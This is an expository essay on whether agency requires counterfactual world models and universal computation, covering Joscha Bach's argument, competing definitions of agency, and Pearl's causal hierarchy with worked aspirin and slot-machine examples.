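# Whether agency requires counterfactual world models and universal computation, and which systems qualify

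## The argument that only a computer can be an agent

In the broadest sense used in philosophy, biology and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. People who study agency agree that a person crossing the road to reach a shop is an agent, and almost all agree that a stone rolling downhill is not. They disagree about cases in between, such as bacteria, thermostats, hurricanes, companies and chess programs. Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, has argued in essays and interviews since 2017 that an agent guides its actions with a model of futures that have not happened. He holds that a system able to build interesting models of this kind is typically a universal computer, a machine that can run any program. On this view, cells and some machines can be agents, but thermostats, storms and particles cannot.

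### From thermostat to agent

Bach starts with the thermostat, the simplest example of a controller, which is a system that measures a quantity and acts to keep it near a target value, called the setpoint. In *Joscha Bach*, a 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he lists the other parts: a sensor that measures the deviation from the setpoint, an effector that can change the regulated value, and an environment that keeps disturbing it. If r is the setpoint and y(t) is the room temperature at time t, the error is e(t) = r − y(t). The thermostat's whole rule is to switch the heating on when e(t) rises above some small threshold and off when it falls below another. This rule refers only to the present moment, and Bach says that a thermostat has no model.

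A controller has to predict when it must keep the error small over a long period. Suppose a house has underfloor heating that takes three hours to warm the rooms, and frost will arrive at midnight. A thermostat switches the heating on only once the rooms are cold, so the household shivers until three in the morning. A better controller would start at nine, while the rooms are still warm, making the evening stuffy but the night comfortable. To do this, it needs to know the future temperature, which a thermometer can't measure. Bach's own example is a person whose setpoint is a comfortable life. That person may have to become uncomfortable first, and can tell that this is worth doing only by using a model of what will happen and when.

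A world model is internal structure from which a system, or someone inspecting it, can derive how the system's surroundings behave. Having one is still not enough for agency, since a weather service predicts the frost and can do nothing about it. The heating controller's model has to include the controller's own actions as well. It can then run the model twice, once with the heating starting at nine and once with it starting at midnight, and compare the two temperature curves. These are hypothetical futures, meaning what would follow from actions not yet taken, and at most one of them will ever happen. Planning is choosing an action by working out and comparing several such futures. If ŷ(t+k | a) stands for the temperature that the model predicts k hours ahead under action a, the planner picks the action that makes

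|r − ŷ(t+1 | a)| + |r − ŷ(t+2 | a)| + … + |r − ŷ(t+H | a)|

as small as possible over a horizon of H hours. The thermostat's rule has no a to vary and no ŷ to compute.

The model also has to get causes right. In the house's records, heating and cold rooms go together, because the heating runs on cold nights. A controller that knew only this correlation might conclude that switching the heating off would warm the house. Planning takes a causal model, one that says what would change if the controller acted. A model that can represent courses of events that are not actual, hypothetical futures among them, is a counterfactual world model in the wide sense that the argument needs. (Philosophers also use "counterfactual" more strictly, for what would have happened had the past gone differently.)

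In Clearer Thinking's *Is the universe a computer?* (2022), Bach tells Spencer Greenberg that a controller has a preference about how something should be in the future. It becomes an agent when it can model that future, because it can then work out that its actions make the future branch and that some branches are preferable to others. In 2021 he had defined an agent slightly differently, as a controller with a "set point generator", meaning that it produces its targets as well as pursuing them. A thermostat that chose its own night-time temperature from a table would meet the 2021 definition but not the 2022 one, because it would have no model of anything. The argument that only a computer can be an agent depends on the 2022 definition, which Bach has kept since.

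A future has to be modelled before it can guide action, because an event that has not happened yet cannot physically cause anything. Bach discusses this in *Worldviews*, a later conversation hosted by Jim Rutt. He gives the example of a hungry person who gets up, looks for one food, fails to find it and looks for another. The purpose of having eaten explains the whole series of actions better than any single earlier event does. Bach suggests that, from the controller's own perspective, the future is causing the behaviour. Rutt objected that predictions of the future do the causing, and Bach agreed that physically there has to be a representation in the present.

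The idea that a creature might test actions on a model before taking them long predates Bach's argument. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that an organism with a small-scale model in its head of the world and its own possible actions could try out alternatives, choose the best and respond to situations before they arose. Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorted creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour. Darwinian creatures are born with their behaviour, and natural selection removes those whose behaviour is bad. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try things out in the world and repeat what works, which is a sound method as long as their first mistake doesn't kill them. Popperian creatures try things out in an inner environment first, so that, in a phrase Dennett took from the philosopher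 Karl Popper, their hypotheses die in their stead. Neither Craik nor Dennett made universal computation a condition for testing actions this way, which is the requirement Bach adds.

### What universal computation means

Bach uses "computation" in a wide sense and a narrow one, and the argument is trivial in the wide sense. On Clearer Thinking, he describes computation as just states and regular transitions between them, and he says this notion means relatively little on its own. A thermostat with two states computes in this sense, and so does a storm with a great many.

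The narrow sense goes back to Alan Turing, who in 1936 described an imaginary device with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Turing showed that one such machine, with the right table, can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. This ability to run any program, given enough memory and time, is called universal computation or Turing completeness. A finite automaton, such as a turnstile or a traffic light, has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. A finite automaton can check that the brackets in a formula match only up to a fixed depth of nesting, because it needs a separate state for each level.

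A computer's universality does not depend on what it is made of. Bach illustrates this with the video game Minecraft, in which players build working computers out of redstone, a material in the game. He says such a computer could in principle run Minecraft itself, though very slowly.

A universal machine is useful for modelling because it can hold a description of a state of affairs in memory and apply any transition rule to it. It can therefore step through the behaviour of any system that can be described in those terms, whereas a thermostat can only go through the one pattern of states that its wiring allows. Bach told Rutt that a computer can simulate an arbitrary universe "until it runs out of memory". Turing's machine has an endless tape, but all physical memory is finite, so a laptop is strictly speaking a very large finite automaton. Anyone who calls a physical object universal is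 describing what it could do with more memory.

### What Bach has claimed, and when

In 2017 the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on the foundations of physics, held an essay competition on how mindless mathematical laws can give rise to aims and intention. Aguirre and Foster later collected the prize-winning entries in *Wandering Towards a Goal*. Bach's entry asked how a physical system can have goals rather than just attractor states, which are states a system settles into, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. A reader in the online discussion identified the essay's central question as the minimum needed to build a system that can model causes, assign preferences and make decisions, and asked why nature produces such systems so often.

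Bach replied that the utility of modelling drives the process and that evolution enables it. In his view, systems that can regulate themselves adaptively, through "information processing that is general enough for universal computation", will on average outperform similar systems if they develop a model that allows for goal-directed action. This claim is weaker than the one in this section's heading. It implies that a system with universal computation will on average benefit from developing a model, but it leaves open whether a system without universal computation could have a model, or a goal, by other means.

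The claim in the other direction appears in the 2021 interview. Lex Fridman asked whether there are agents all the way down, given that a nation consists of people and people consist of cells. Bach answered that agents exist from the level of life upward and only "rarely" below it. He said that control systems sometimes emerge at random in lifeless nature, but that they are not very interesting agents, because making an interesting model of the world typically takes a Turing-complete system. He described the cell as such a system. It has a tape of DNA with a read-write head that can perform arbitrary computations, a membrane, and a chemistry that it keeps from running down to equilibrium. People can build lifeless machines with the same ability, but apart from cells and the things living beings have made, Bach knows of nothing in nature that has it. When Fridman suggested that a very different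 kind of life might exist unnoticed, Bach allowed that this was possible.

A year later he told Greenberg that agents are "typically Turing complete, in some sense". In *How a Spiritual Worldview Explains Consciousness*, Bach (2025) defined agency as the ability to control future states in tasks that go beyond simple chemical reactions in the present. He made the same distinction in *Conversation between Joscha Bach, Chris Fields, and Michael Levin*, where he counted cells as agents but not the simplest physical systems.

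### The argument in four premises

Bach makes his case in conversation and does not number his steps. The following is a reconstruction.

1. Agents select among possible futures.
2. Selecting among possible futures needs a counterfactual world model.
3. Building such models needs universal computation.
4. In nature, only cells and what cells make have universal computation.

Therefore, in nature, only cells and what cells make can be agents.

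"What cells make" covers animals, plants, the machines that people build, and groups. Bach told another reader of his 2017 essay that nation states are certainly agents, and he gave Fridman the example of Angela Merkel acting on behalf of Germany. The argument also doesn't show that every computer is an agent. An idle laptop is capable of universal computation but has no preferences, and Bach grants that ordinary software is not agentic.

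If each premise holds without exception, the conclusion follows. But Bach's wording of premise 3 includes "typically", which allows exceptions and weakens the conclusion to the one he actually stated, that agents below the level of life are rare and not very interesting. One planner that is not a universal computer would refute the strict version of the argument but not Bach's hedged version.

The heating controller above could be such a planner, since it compares two starting times over a single night and a small fixed circuit could do the sums. A defender can reply that the circuit uses a model it did not build. An engineer worked out how floors and rooms exchange heat, and the engineer is a product of cells. The argument therefore depends heavily on what "building" means in premise 3. Universal computation looks like a natural requirement if an agent must be able to build models of whatever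 it meets, but an excessive one if the agent only has to run a model supplied by evolution or a designer.

A similar worry applies to premise 2. A timer that starts the heating at nine every evening would keep the house just as warm on this particular night, without any model. It has a policy, a rule that maps its situation to an action, but somebody else did the planning. An observer who saw only the warm rooms could not tell the timer from the planner. The two differ when conditions change, such as when the frost comes at six, but it takes some argument to show that agency depends on that difference.

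Bach explains most clearly in his interview with Greenberg why he demands so much of the model. Many patterns in the world are correlations, which a fairly simple mechanism can pick up. But the world also contains other agents, and an agent can change its internal state and so respond differently to the same stimulus from one day to the next. To predict an agent, a modeller has to come up with something like a program, and Bach asks at what level a system becomes capable of designing Turing machines as models of its environment. This argument gives premise 3 real support for animals that hunt, court or deceive one another, but much less for a creature that has to deal only with temperature and sugar.

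In support of premise 4, Bach has identified two different computers. In 2021 he located the computer inside the cell, in the DNA and the machinery that reads it. In 2025 he located it in the multicellular organism, whose cells pass conditional messages to their neighbours and can together process arbitrary information if they coordinate on how to do it. If only the second description is right, single cells no longer qualify as agents, and the boundary of agency no longer falls at the origin of life. *Survival*, a chapter from the research programme Antikythera, argues from reproduction instead, claiming that open-ended evolution requires a self-copying constructor that is necessarily also a Turing machine. Whether real cells fit any of these descriptions is a question for biology.

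Premise 1 seems the least controversial of the four, but Bach himself complicates it. He told Fridman that an agent is a class of models that observers use to interpret parts of the universe, not necessarily a thing in the universe, and that the choice of model depends partly on what the observer knows. For example, a parent who doesn't understand a child's behaviour treats the child as an agent with its own goals, but would see something automatic if they could predict every move. On this view, it is hard to say why an observer shouldn't treat a thermostat as an agent whenever that is convenient. Bach guards against this by including the world model in the description, so that seeing something as an agent means seeing it as a controller that models its world. Others would not accept this description. Some count far simpler systems as agents, and in Brain Inspired's *Johannes Jaeger* (2026)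 the guest, a researcher and philosopher, insists that organisms differ fundamentally from machines of any kind.

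## What counts as an agent

Premise 1 of the argument, that agents select among possible futures, is close to a definition of agency, and researchers have proposed at least three others. Some define an agent as a system that keeps itself in existence, some as a system that reaches its goals in many ways, and some as anything an observer can usefully describe in terms of goals. If one of these definitions is right, Bach's argument applies to only some agents.

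The thermostat, a bacterium climbing a sugar gradient and a chess program show how the definitions differ. A bacterium such as *E. coli* finds sugar by swimming straight for a while, tumbling, and setting off in a random direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so over time it drifts towards the source. A traditional chess program lists its legal moves, works out the possible replies several moves deep, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score.

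### Agents that weigh options

Under Bach's deliberative definition, an agent is a system that plans, choosing its actions by comparing their predicted outcomes. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) proposes a looser definition for AI systems, called "functional agency". It requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, using information from the environment, and to represent how actions relate to outcomes. The system need not compare several outcomes before each action, although the physicists Adlam, McQueen and Waegell include that comparison in their three conditions for agency.

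The best reason for the deliberative definition is that it separates acting for an outcome from acting out of habit. A commuter who drives to the old office on the first day of a new job is following a well-practised policy without checking where it leads. When the same commuter takes a detour because of roadworks, they are using a model of where the roads lead.

Research on learning machines supports the distinction. *The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz 2016) quotes the physicist Hans Briegel on why he designed a machine that can "think for a while" before acting. An animal's reflexes can change as it learns, but in a reflex the stimulus still leads directly to movement. To reflect on what to do, a system has to call up memories without moving, so those memories can't be part of the reflex circuit. In Briegel's design, called projective simulation, a stimulus starts a random walk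 through stored episodes, and the system acts when the walk reaches an episode with the right features. The system can also recombine episodes into experiences it never had. Briegel stresses that this requires a suitably structured memory but no sophisticated computation. If he is right, premise 3 needs a defence even if premise 1 is true.

Critics find the definition too narrow for skilled action. A goalkeeper facing a penalty, for example, has no time to compare dives. A defender can answer that the goalkeeper is able to deliberate at other times, but this reply doesn't work for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo combined a search through possible continuations with a policy network, which maps a position straight to a move. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that the policy network plays at a high level even without the search. Unless the network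 holds a model implicitly, AlphaGo stops being an agent under the definition when the search is switched off, even though it still plays to win. The definition also looks too broad, because a script that compares the prices of two delivery routes and books the cheaper one meets it.

### Agents that maintain themselves

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain that most definitions explain agency with words that are just as unclear, such as "perceive", "act" and "goal". Their version of the organisational account replaces these words with three conditions, all of which an agent must meet.

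The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container fails because the container holds it together. A clock also fails because what counts as part of it depends on people who want to tell the time. A cell meets the condition because it builds and repairs its own membrane.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system to be the source of its activity. Spending energy is a poor test of this, since a gliding bird spends very little and is still steering. Statistical influence is a poor test as well, since someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it follow almost the same path through the air. Barandiaran and his co-authors instead describe the coupling of a system and its environment with two equations,

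dS/dt = F_Q(S, E) and dE/dt = G_Q(S, E),

where S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. These equations treat both sides alike. An agent breaks the symmetry by sometimes changing one of the conditions itself:

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q and T is the interval during which the change happens.

The diver's muscles change p from standing on rock to falling freely, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails this condition because the mother regulates its temperature.

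Normativity requires the activity to serve a norm that comes from the system. Parkinson's tremors start in the person's body and use the person's energy, but they are not actions because they serve no norm of the person's.

Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that can meet all three conditions. Each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The network also depends on conditions in its environment, and it changes its coupling with the environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) extends this account from the first protocells to human autonomy.

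The best reason for the organisational definition is that it explains failure. A planet can't fail to obey the law of gravitation. A thermostat that lets the pipes freeze has failed by its owner's standards, but the cold doesn't affect whether it continues to exist as a thermostat. A cell that runs out of sugar has failed by a standard that follows from what a cell is, because it needs fuel to continue existing as a cell.

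The definition does not easily account for self-destructive behaviour. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a hunger striker starves on purpose. Barandiaran and his co-authors can reply that the network need not be a metabolism. They also allow for self-sustaining habits, patterns of brain activity and social identities, so a hunger striker may be maintaining a political identity at the body's expense. They therefore hold that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that robots might qualify, whereas some other critics of the machine view hold that no computer could reproduce the agency of living things. However, the more kinds of network the definition admits, the harder it is to explain why software could never be one.

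Reflexes cause a different problem, because Barandiaran and his co-authors admit they don't know what to say about behaviour that serves the organism but runs independently of the rest of it. Their example of a bacterial agent is one whose metabolism regulates its swimming. But the biologist Julius Adler showed in 1969 that *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals it can hardly metabolise, which looks much more like a reflex.

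### Agents that reach an end by many routes

The purposive account defines agency by what a system achieves rather than how it is built. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* describes the version that the philosopher Denis Walsh published in 2015. In this version, an agent is a purposive system whose ends are its own. A system is purposive if it can attain and maintain an end across a range of conditions, from different starting points and through different mechanisms. It shows persistence when it holds its course despite a disturbance, and plasticity when it changes course to compensate for one.

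Fulda's example is a cheetah chasing a gazelle. If the gazelle had jumped left or right, the cheetah would have turned the same way. More generally, if a system does φ in order to achieve ψ, then, other things being equal, it would have done φ* instead if ψ had required φ*. An experimenter can test this without examining the system's internals, by holding the goal fixed, varying the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour varies to match.

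This account makes good sense of explanations that hold across very different creatures. An amoeba hunts paramecia by following chemicals and engulfing its prey, using none of the cheetah's mechanisms. A full description of either predator's mechanism would show how it came to turn left, but not what the two hunts have in common, which is that each predator turns as it must to catch its prey.

Marbles are a problem for Fulda's account. A marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone nudges it, it gets there by another route. Fulda would presumably deny that the marble adjusts its behaviour to reach the bottom, but some of his examples are hard to distinguish from the marble. He counts protein folding among the signs of cellular agency because the protein settles into energetically favourable shapes that the cell needs. But a folding protein moves towards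 lower energy, much as the marble does.

The requirement that the ends be the system's own rules out thermostats and guided missiles, whose ends Fulda calls derivative because designers determined them. But suppose a laboratory built a bacterium from scratch to clean up oil spills, and it was identical to a wild one. It would be odd to call only the wild one an agent. Fulda could say that the laboratory's bacterium still has ends of its own because it keeps itself alive, but then his test for agency would depend on self-maintenance. He proposes combining the two accounts, using the purposive one to identify agents and the organisational one to explain what physically makes them up.

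### Agents for an observer

Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. For example, the easiest way to predict what a good chess computer will do is to ask what the best move would be. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics, and the design stance, which relies on how the thing is supposed to work. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes two views of belief. A realist thinks that having a belief is like having a virus, a matter of fact about what is inside the person, while an interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent.

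Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes a passage in which Dennett compares a Martian, who can chart people's physical movements, with an Earthling, who predicts them from beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone without the intentional stance. Dennett took this to show that human affairs contain real patterns that survive a great deal of physical disturbance, and he did not conclude that goals are fictions.

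Orseau and his co-authors turned the stance into a calculation. An observer watches a system's inputs x and outputs y and considers two kinds of explanation. A device follows a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. M_d is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over many possible devices, and M_g is the same average over many possible goals. If the observer starts out undecided, then

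P(agent | y, x) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

They tested this on a triangle moving around a grid of walls and four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times as probable as the device explanation. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times as probable. On another path, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon but turned towards the green one before arriving. For this path, an observer who allowed for changes of goal would favour the agent explanation by hundreds of trillions to one, whereas an observer who assumed a single fixed goal would favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one.

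Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices the observer makes. The observer has to decide where the system's boundary lies, such as whether a stick is part of the person using it, and which causal variables to consider when asking where an action came from. The observer also has to decide which goals are meaningful, because a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could be assigned the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, and a rock the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Finally, the observer has to decide whether any change in output counts as adaptation or only a change in the rule that produces it. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs adapts only in the first sense.

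The organisational account is open to the same argument, since Barandiaran and his co-authors concede that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a changing condition and what as an ordinary interaction. But Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, and they say they have yet to define a frame precisely or give a proof. Something can depend on a frame without being arbitrary. Speed does, and physicists can convert it exactly from one frame to another. Some of the choices may also be less free than they look. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) proposes a purely statistical test for individuals, in which every part of a pattern must make every other part more probable. Soap bubbles also pass this test, and Biehl doesn't define goals, so his method could settle where an individual's boundary lies without settling whether it is an agent.

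Any view on which agents exist only for observers also faces a regress. An observer who picks out systems and describes their goals seems to be an agent, and if the observer's agency depends on a second observer, it is hard to see where the series stops. Barandiaran and his co-authors use this argument to show that some systems must distinguish themselves from their surroundings without an observer.

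### The three cases compared

| Definition | Thermostat | Bacterium climbing a sugar gradient | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative | No, it has no model | No, it compares the present with the past and not one future with another | Yes, as long as it searches |
| Organisational | No, its norm comes from outside | Yes, if its metabolism regulates its swimming | No, its norm comes from outside |
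| Purposive | No, its end is derivative | Yes | No, its end is derivative |
| Interpretive | Borderline | Depends on what the observer knows | Yes, for almost any observer |

Orseau and his co-authors treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "start heating if it's too cold" and "keep the room near the target" are about equally simple descriptions. The entry for the bacterium follows from their method, though they did not test one. An observer who sees only the bacterium's path will probably say that it is looking for sugar. Knowing its rule for tumbling would let the observer give a short mechanical description that doesn't involve a goal.

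The bacterium and the chess program swap classifications between the first two rows. Many AI researchers would find it absurd to call a cell with a simple tumbling rule an agent but not a program that beats every human player, while many biologists would find the reverse absurd because the program has nothing at stake. Räz instead holds that agents must acquire control over their actions by learning. This gives a chess program that taught itself a stronger claim to agency than one that follows its programmers' rules, but it also implies that newborn babies are not agents, which Räz accepts.

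### Is the dispute only about a word?

One way to test whether people disagree only about the word "agent" is to stop using it and see what they still disagree about. Almost everyone would accept that the chess program searches, that it doesn't maintain its own hardware and that people gave it its goal. They would also accept that the bacterium keeps itself alive and follows a simple rule for tumbling. To that extent, the table records different uses of one word.

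Two disagreements would remain even if everyone used the same words. The first is about where norms and goals come from. Barandiaran and his co-authors think a cell's norms are facts about the cell, while Abel and colleagues think any talk of goals needs a principle from outside. The second is about whether biology needs to mention goals. Fulda thinks it would lose real explanations if it stopped.

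Bach's argument also depends on the definition. On the deliberative definition, premise 1 is true by stipulation, and premise 2 nearly follows, because a system can't compare outcomes that nothing in it represents. Premises 3 and 4 still need evidence. On the organisational definition, premise 1 is false if the bacterium is an agent. Bach's conclusion might still be roughly true, since the clearest examples of self-maintaining systems with their own norms are alive, but universal computation would not be the reason.

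The purposive definition makes premise 1 ambiguous. The cheetah selects among possible futures in the sense that, of the many ways the chase could unfold, it tends to bring about one in which it eats. But there can be a fact about what the cheetah would have done had the gazelle turned right without the cheetah representing that fact. If "selecting" means no more than this, premise 1 is true and premise 2 does not follow from it. On the interpretive definition, premise 1 means only that observers describe agents as selecting, and the model that premise 2 requires might be the observer's.

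We can avoid most of this by asking what a system must have to do what deliberating agents do, whether or not people call it an agent. For example, deliberating agents can pick a good action in a situation that is new to them without first trying the bad ones. Premises 2 and 3 can be read as claims about what this requires, and premise 4 as a claim about where in nature the necessary equipment exists. On this reading, the truth of these three premises doesn't depend on how people use the word "agent", and premise 1 only introduces the topic. But the conclusion narrows to the claim that in nature only cells and what they make can deliberate, which leaves open whether a bacterium that can't deliberate is another kind of agent.

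### Whose model is it?

Bach's criterion is ambiguous too. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that an agent is a class of models, which sounds like the interpretive view. But he also requires an agent to have a world model, which could be a structure inside the system or just part of an observer's description of it.

If the model is only part of an observer's description, the criterion excludes very little. Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, note that even simple feedback systems can look like reasoners that update a model of their surroundings when the observer invents the model. Their example is Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines that appear to pursue goals although nothing in them implements a model. An observer could describe a thermostat the same way, and it would then have the model that Bach says it lacks.

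The argument therefore needs the model to be inside the system. Some of what Bach says fits this reading. He told Fridman that people discover they are agents by noticing that when they change their own control model, things in the world change. Such a model has effects whether or not anyone is watching. His example of a child fits less well. The child no longer looks like an agent to a parent who can predict its every move, but the child's brain contains the same models before and after the parent works them out.

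An observer may still have a real choice about which system to consider, such as Angela Merkel or Germany. But if the model has to be inside the system, the observer has no further choice, because whether the chosen system contains a model is a matter of fact.

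## What kind of causal knowledge planning needs

Premise 2 uses "counterfactual" in the wide sense. So does *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which builds a counterfactual world model by copying the model of a dice game and changing the copy so that the red die has a six on every side. In the strict sense, which is usual in the study of causation, a counterfactual is about a particular case and takes into account what did happen in it. Strict counterfactuals are much harder to know, so premise 2 is far harder for an agent to meet if planning depends on them.

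### Three questions about a headache

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) describes these as seeing, doing and imagining, and one of its examples is a person who takes aspirin for a headache. Some invented numbers make the differences exact. Suppose a woman keeps a diary of 200 headaches. For each one, she notes whether she took aspirin (X = 1) or not (X = 0), and whether the headache went away within an hour (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0). Half the headaches are severe, and she takes aspirin mostly for those, but she doesn't note severity in the diary.

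| | With aspirin | Gone in an hour | Without aspirin | Gone in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 90 | 45 (50%) | 10 | 2 (20%) |
| Mild | 10 | 9 (90%) | 90 | 72 (80%) |
| All | 100 | 54 (54%) | 100 | 74 (74%) |

The lowest level is association, written P(y|x), which is the probability of outcome y among cases in which X happened to be x. The diary contains only the bottom row of the table, so it shows headaches going away 54% of the time with aspirin and 74% without.

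The middle level is intervention, written P(y|do(x)). This is the probability of y if someone sets X to x, regardless of what would otherwise have decided it. If the woman took aspirin for every headache, half of the severe ones and 90% of the mild ones would go, which makes 140 out of 200, or 70%. If she never took it, only 100 would go, or 50%. With u standing for severity, the two levels differ in a single term:

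P(y|x) = Σ_u P(y|x, u) P(u|x)

P(y|do(x)) = Σ_u P(y|x, u) P(u)

90% of the headaches she treated were severe, compared with only 50% of all her headaches. An intervention removes the influence of severity on whether she takes aspirin and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

The highest level is the strict counterfactual, written P(y_x|x', y'). This is the probability that Y would have been y if X had been x, given that X was in fact x' and Y was in fact y'. For example, the woman took aspirin last Tuesday and her headache went away, and she wonders whether it would have gone away without the aspirin. The subscript refers to a second world in which she didn't take it. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) defines such questions so that the two worlds share all their background factors, which means the headache must be the same one in both.

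To answer her, we would use what happened on Tuesday to work out what kind of headache it probably was, then remove the aspirin and recalculate. But even perfect experiments don't settle the answer. They would show that 50% of severe headaches go away with aspirin and 20% go away without it, but not whether the 20% are among the 50%. If aspirin never prolongs a headache, they are. In that case, 18 of the 90 severe headaches she treated and 8 of the 10 mild ones would have gone away without it, which is 26 of the 54 that went away, or 48%. But if aspirin cures some headaches and prolongs others, the figure could be as low as 7 in 54, or 13%, with the same experimental results. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) states the general rule that each level includes the ones below it, but the lower levels don't determine the higher ones.

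### Choosing between actions

A planner that relied on association would not use the aspirin, because 74% is better than 54%. Park and Lee give a starker case, in which doctors give one treatment to their oldest patients and another to everyone else. For one choice of the numbers in their model, 25% of the patients given the second treatment recover, and none of those given the first do. But if everyone got the first treatment, 40% would recover, compared with 20% if everyone got the second. The better treatment looks useless because the doctors give it only to people who would not have recovered on either.

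A planner can make the same mistake about its own behaviour. The woman might reason that if she takes an aspirin, her headache is probably a severe one, and that her prospects are therefore poor. Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, argues that an agent has to treat its own actions as choices and not as evidence. Let p be a hypothesis about how the world works, w(p) its initial weight, and ν_p(o|…) the probability it gives to an observation. After actions a₁, a₂, … and observations o₁, o₂, …, the agent's new weight for the hypothesis is proportional to

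w(p) × ν_p(o₁|a₁) × ν_p(o₂|a₁, o₁, a₂) × …

An outside observer would also multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to the agent's actions. Ortega leaves those probabilities out, so the agent learns only from how the world responds. His agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the weights, and does what that hypothesis predicts an agent in its place would do, without comparing outcomes. If even this agent must distinguish interventions from evidence, planners aren't the only agents that need knowledge at the middle level.

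Knowing P(y|do(x)) doesn't always require a model, however. If the woman tossed a coin each time she had a headache to decide whether to take aspirin, she would eventually learn the 70% and 50% figures from experience and could choose by comparing them. Machine-learning researchers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine, because the learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payouts.

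Experience of this kind doesn't help with an action she has never tried. Ten remedies that she can use or leave out give 1,024 combinations, and a learner that treats these as unrelated has to try them all. Park and Lee instead start from a diagram of what causes what, and use it to rule out interventions that can't affect the outcome or can't be the best choice. Premise 2 is most convincing here, because an agent needs a causal model to judge new actions, whereas a list of past results is enough for familiar ones. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a related result for agents that adapt to many changes in their surroundings, though the causal models in their theorem cover only associations and interventions.

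The woman doesn't need the strict counterfactual to decide whether to take aspirin for her next headache. Her chance of recovery is 70% with aspirin and 50% without it, whether 13% or 48% of her past recoveries would have happened anyway. The 13% and 48% figures concern the background factors behind her past headaches, and the next headache will have its own.

Some background factors last, such as an agent's preferences. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (2021) describes an artificial agent that enters a room through one of two gates and picks up either a red or a green pill. After seeing it take the red pill with the left gate open, an analyst who knows the population of similar agents can infer with probability 0.996 that it prefers red. The analyst can then make a strict counterfactual claim, that the agent would have taken the red pill if the right gate had been open instead.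 But a planner who wants to know what the agent will do tomorrow, when the right gate opens, needs only an ordinary prediction based on the inferred preference. The strict counterfactual is useful for explaining what the agent did or deciding who was to blame.

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* grades several systems by Pearl's levels and puts the self-driving car at intervention, because it models how steering and braking change its position and speed. It puts only humans at the counterfactual level. The paper bases these grades on judgement rather than tests, but a car that can predict where each manoeuvre would take it has what it needs to choose between them, even if it cannot work out what would have happened had it chosen differently.

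### The gambler's inclination

The highest level does seem to help with some choices. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, imagine a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that it can predict which machine a gambler will choose if it knows both whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The gamblers don't know this. The machines can sense both conditions, and the casino uses them to set the chance of winning. The four combinations, shown in the table, are equally common.

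| Gambler | Lights | Inclined towards | M1 pays out | M2 pays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the machine that attracts the gambler is the worse one. Gamblers who follow their inclination win

(0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15

of the time. The law in this story demands at least 0.30, so the state sends inspectors, who pay people to play a machine chosen at random. M1 pays out (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30 of the time and M2 pays out (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30, so the casino passes. Bareinboim and his co-authors also ran four standard bandit algorithms on the machines. These algorithms look for the machine with the higher P(win|do(machine)), and as both figures are 0.30, they did no better than tossing a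 coin.

Suppose a gambler is about to play M1 but first considers what M2 would pay someone with the same inclination. Gamblers choose M1 in only two rows of the table, when they are sober and the lights are off or when they are drunk and the lights are blinking. In those rows M1 pays (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15 on average and M2 pays (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. For a gambler about to play M2, the averages are the same with the machines swapped. Someone who always goes against their inclination therefore wins 45% of the time, three times as often as an ordinary gambler.

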